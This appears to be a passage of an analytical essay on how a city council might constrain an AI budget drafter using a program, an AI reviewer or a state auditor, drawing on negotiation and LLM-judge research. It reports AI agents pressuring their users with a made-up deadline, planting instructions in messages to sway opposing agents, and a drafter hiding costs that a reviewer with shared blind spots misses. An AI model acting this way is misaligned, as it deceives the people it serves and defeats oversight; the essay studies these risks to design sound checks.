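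The city cannot simply copy this agreement. Neither a 4% rise nor an 8% rise could be changed in a way that benefits both sides, so the agreement would have to leave those outcomes alone. If it only replaced the breakdown with a temporary rise of 1%, standing firm would hurt less, and both sides might give their delegates tougher orders. To improve the agreed outcomes too, the two sides would need something from outside the dispute, perhaps a joint project that neither would otherwise propose.

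*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) studies programs that can renegotiate. If two programs would otherwise reach a wasteful outcome, they switch to one that both sides prefer. The city's program and the drafter might switch from a breakdown to a rise of 5%, halfway between their limits. But a council that expected this would be tempted to start with a limit below 4%, so the improvement is safe only if expecting renegotiation does not change the original orders.

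### Giving orders to an AI reviewer

The council could instead ask a second AI system to review the budget. According to *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026), several studies have found that language models reject low offers in the ultimatum game, as people do, unless they are told to act as purely rational maximisers. If the council tells its reviewer to do whatever is best for the city, the reviewer may accept 8%, since the council would too. The council should therefore tell it to reject anything above 4%.

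Telling an AI agent to be tough does not always help. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents bought and sold the real belongings of 69 employees without asking them to approve any deal. Sellers who had asked for aggressive bargaining got about $6 more per item, but almost entirely because they had set higher asking prices. After allowing for that, Anthropic found no statistically significant effect on prices or on the chance of a sale. The choice of model mattered more. The stronger of two models sold the same item for $2.68 more and bought it for $2.45 less, when the median price was $12.

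Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, ran a contest in which 253 people wrote instructions for negotiating agents. In about 120,000 negotiations, agents with more dominant instructions gained more from the deals they made, but the two sides together gained less. Dominance had no significant effect on whether they reached a deal. However, a later abstract of the same research links dominant agents to long conversations, and long conversations to failed talks. The participants chose their own instructions, so other differences between the prompts could explain part of these results.

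*Strategic tradeoffs between humans and AI in multi-agent bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared people, language models and specially built statistical agents. The statistical agents gained the most, even though the other players often rejected their aggressive proposals. So higher gains can come with more rejections, at least when a player can keep making new proposals. The city's reviewer can't make proposals and can only accept or reject them.

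Instructions about patience had a much clearer effect in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026). Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations between AI buyers and sellers and gave both agents a figure for each side's patience. These figures accounted for 90% of the explained variation in how the two sides split the gains. The figure in the prompt need not match how much delay actually hurts the agent's owner.

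A likely reason for the contrast is that the other side knew how patient its opponent was, while a forceful manner gives little indication of what an agent will reject. This would fit the earlier finding that visible orders work better than hidden ones. But the studies used different models and games, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### Keeping the reviewer to its orders

Some AI models do not keep to a limit. In Liang and Xu's experiment, the weakest group of models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations. The middle group did so in 0.6%, and the strongest group never did. The models in Liu's test accepted terms worse than their principal's limit in 1% to 26% of disputes.

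Even a reviewer that wrongly approved a 10% rise 26% of the time could hold the city's drafter to 4% if the drafter had only one attempt, but not if it had two. The council should therefore limit resubmissions and have a simple program check the total, since that check needs no judgement.

The reviewer may also reveal too much. In all but one of the models Liu tested, the agent told the other side its principal's limit more often than it broke that limit. When the careful rule-based program revealed its limit, its share of the possible gains fell from 0.70 to zero, because the scripted opponent offered exactly that limit. The council should tell its reviewer only about the 4% limit. If the reviewer also knows that the council could accept 8% and says so, the drafter has a good reason to ask the council to overrule the reviewer.

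*Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026) argues that an AI agent can stay firm in the face of hostility or emotional appeals that would make a person give in. Liu's results partly support this. False urgency and invented rules did not significantly increase breaches of duty, but when the other side put an instruction to the agent in its message, the share of disputes with a breach rose by 16 percentage points. Vaccaro and colleagues also found that the agents best at claiming value used hidden instructions to make their opponents reveal their positions. The drafter could use the same method, because it writes the text that the city's reviewer reads.

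People are often reluctant to let an AI system decide for them. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), 243 people bargained in groups of three and could use an AI adviser, coach or delegate. They preferred the adviser to the delegate by 44% to 19%, but their groups' combined gains rose significantly only with the delegate. People changed or ignored the suggestions they got from the adviser and the coach. A council that treats its reviewer's rejection as advice may likewise persuade itself to accept 8%.

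The reviewer can also put pressure on the council. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports on 11,200 negotiations between AI agents. In some, one agent could consult a user, played by another AI model, who had to approve the deal. Agents with a user got 13.7% more on average than those without, but in 14.3% of games they misled or pressured that user. One agent told its user that it would finalise a deal unless the user objected within two minutes, although the game had no time limit.

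The gain came from what the user told the agent. It disappeared when the user sent only neutral messages such as "I'll leave it to you". About half of it remained when the user gave guidance only at the start. The council could therefore explain its priorities fully before the reviewer sees a draft, and then stay out of the decision.

### When the drafter and the reviewer think alike

Hidden costs are the main reason to use an AI reviewer instead of a program, so it matters whether the reviewer notices them. In the road repairs example, an honest draft brings the drafter 0.4. A draft with the hidden cost brings it 0.7 if it passes and nothing if it fails. The drafter will be honest if the reviewer catches the hidden cost at least 43% of the time.

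Suppose the reviewer would catch 60% of such costs in an unrelated drafter's budgets, which is enough to deter hiding them. But if it shares a blind spot with the city's drafter and so misses half of those, it catches only 30%, and hiding a cost becomes worthwhile. A drafter that can run a copy of the reviewer could do even better by hiding costs that the copy misses.

AI models used as judges may also favour their own work. In *UDA* (2025), several models compared pairs of answers to the same questions. Relative to the other judges, one overrated its own answers by 90% while another underrated its own by 38%, so the same-company problem is not universal. A strong model's answers may also deserve their high scores, so *Beyond the Surface* (2025) proposes comparing each judge's scores with trusted outside judgements. The council could test its reviewer this way on old budgets whose faults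 are already public.

A reviewer from another company may still be too similar to the drafter. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites studies in which AI judges preferred answers from models in their own family, and one in which they preferred models that behave like them.

Models also make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found substantial agreement between models even when both were wrong, and more agreement between models that were more accurate. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that answered wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Yet for 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer.

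*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of three companies' models on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Averaging the forecasts of three equally good forecasters reduces error variance by only 15% when the correlation is 0.77, but by 53% when it is 0.2. A panel of AI reviewers may therefore add little to a single reviewer.

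The forecasting study used older models, but better ones may not solve the problem if models agree more as they become more accurate. None of these studies tested whether a model would reject another model's budget, but they give the council a reason to measure how often its reviewer catches this drafter's errors, instead of relying on the reviewer's general record.

### An auditor or a regulator

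Suppose instead that state law requires the budget to be certified by an auditor whose ideal point is 0.2. The auditor accepts 4% and nothing higher. The drafter can study the law and the auditor's past decisions, and the council cannot easily overrule an official whose power comes from the state. The auditor also adapts to the flood, as any delegate with its own preferences would. It would then accept a rise of 7%, which leaves the council 0.3 worse off.

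However, the council cannot choose the auditor's ideal point. It might be as low as 0.1, perhaps because people blame auditors for budgets that go wrong but not for projects that never start, and the auditor would then reject anything above 2%. The auditor may also take months to review the budget. If the auditor's staff use the drafter's AI model to read it, they may miss the same errors the model does.

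Governments have begun to give institutions power over AI systems. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to restrict general-purpose AI models' access to the EU market. Illinois will require audits of AI developers starting in 2028. Neither measure gives anyone a veto over what an AI system drafts.

The Commission has power over the model, not the budgets it writes, so a model that stays on the market can still write a bad budget. The city also keeps last year's budget unless somebody approves a new one, whereas a developer can release a model without the Commission's prior approval, and the model stays available unless the Commission acts. The Commission's power will therefore influence developers only if they expect it to order the removal of a model that many people already use.

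An audit is a veto only if somebody has to act on its findings. An auditor who can only report leaves the decision to whoever reads the report. Who appoints the auditor also matters, because a developer that can replace a strict auditor with a milder one has the same power as a veto holder that can dismiss its delegate.

### What the council would lose with each delegate

The table gives the council's loss with each delegate, calculated from the limits and catch rates above. The assumptions are that the council cannot overrule the delegate, the drafter has one attempt, and the auditor catches at least 43% of hidden costs.

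| Situation | Program | AI reviewer that catches 60% | AI reviewer that catches 30% | Auditor at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The drafter can change only the total | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The drafter can also hide a cost of 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.33 | 0 |
| A flood makes 5% the lowest workable rise | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

If the council decided for itself, it would lose 0.4 in the first situation and 0.6 in the flood. The weaker AI reviewer does slightly worse than the program when the drafter can hide a cost. It catches too few hidden costs to deter the drafter, and each time it catches one, the city is left with last year's budget.

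The council could improve the result in the last row by giving the program and the AI reviewer a second limit of 5% that applies only if the state declares an emergency. The council's loss in the flood would then be 0.1, less than with the auditor.

The council could also require both the program and the AI reviewer to approve the budget. The program would hold the total to 4%, and a reviewer that caught 60% of hidden costs would deter the drafter from hiding any. But if the reviewer also wrongly rejected one honest budget in ten, and the city could not resubmit it, the council would lose 0.04 on average. For unforeseen emergencies, the council could let only the auditor suspend the program and the reviewer and decide alone. The flood would then bring a rise of 7%, as in the table, and the drafter would gain nothing by pressing the council to switch the program off.
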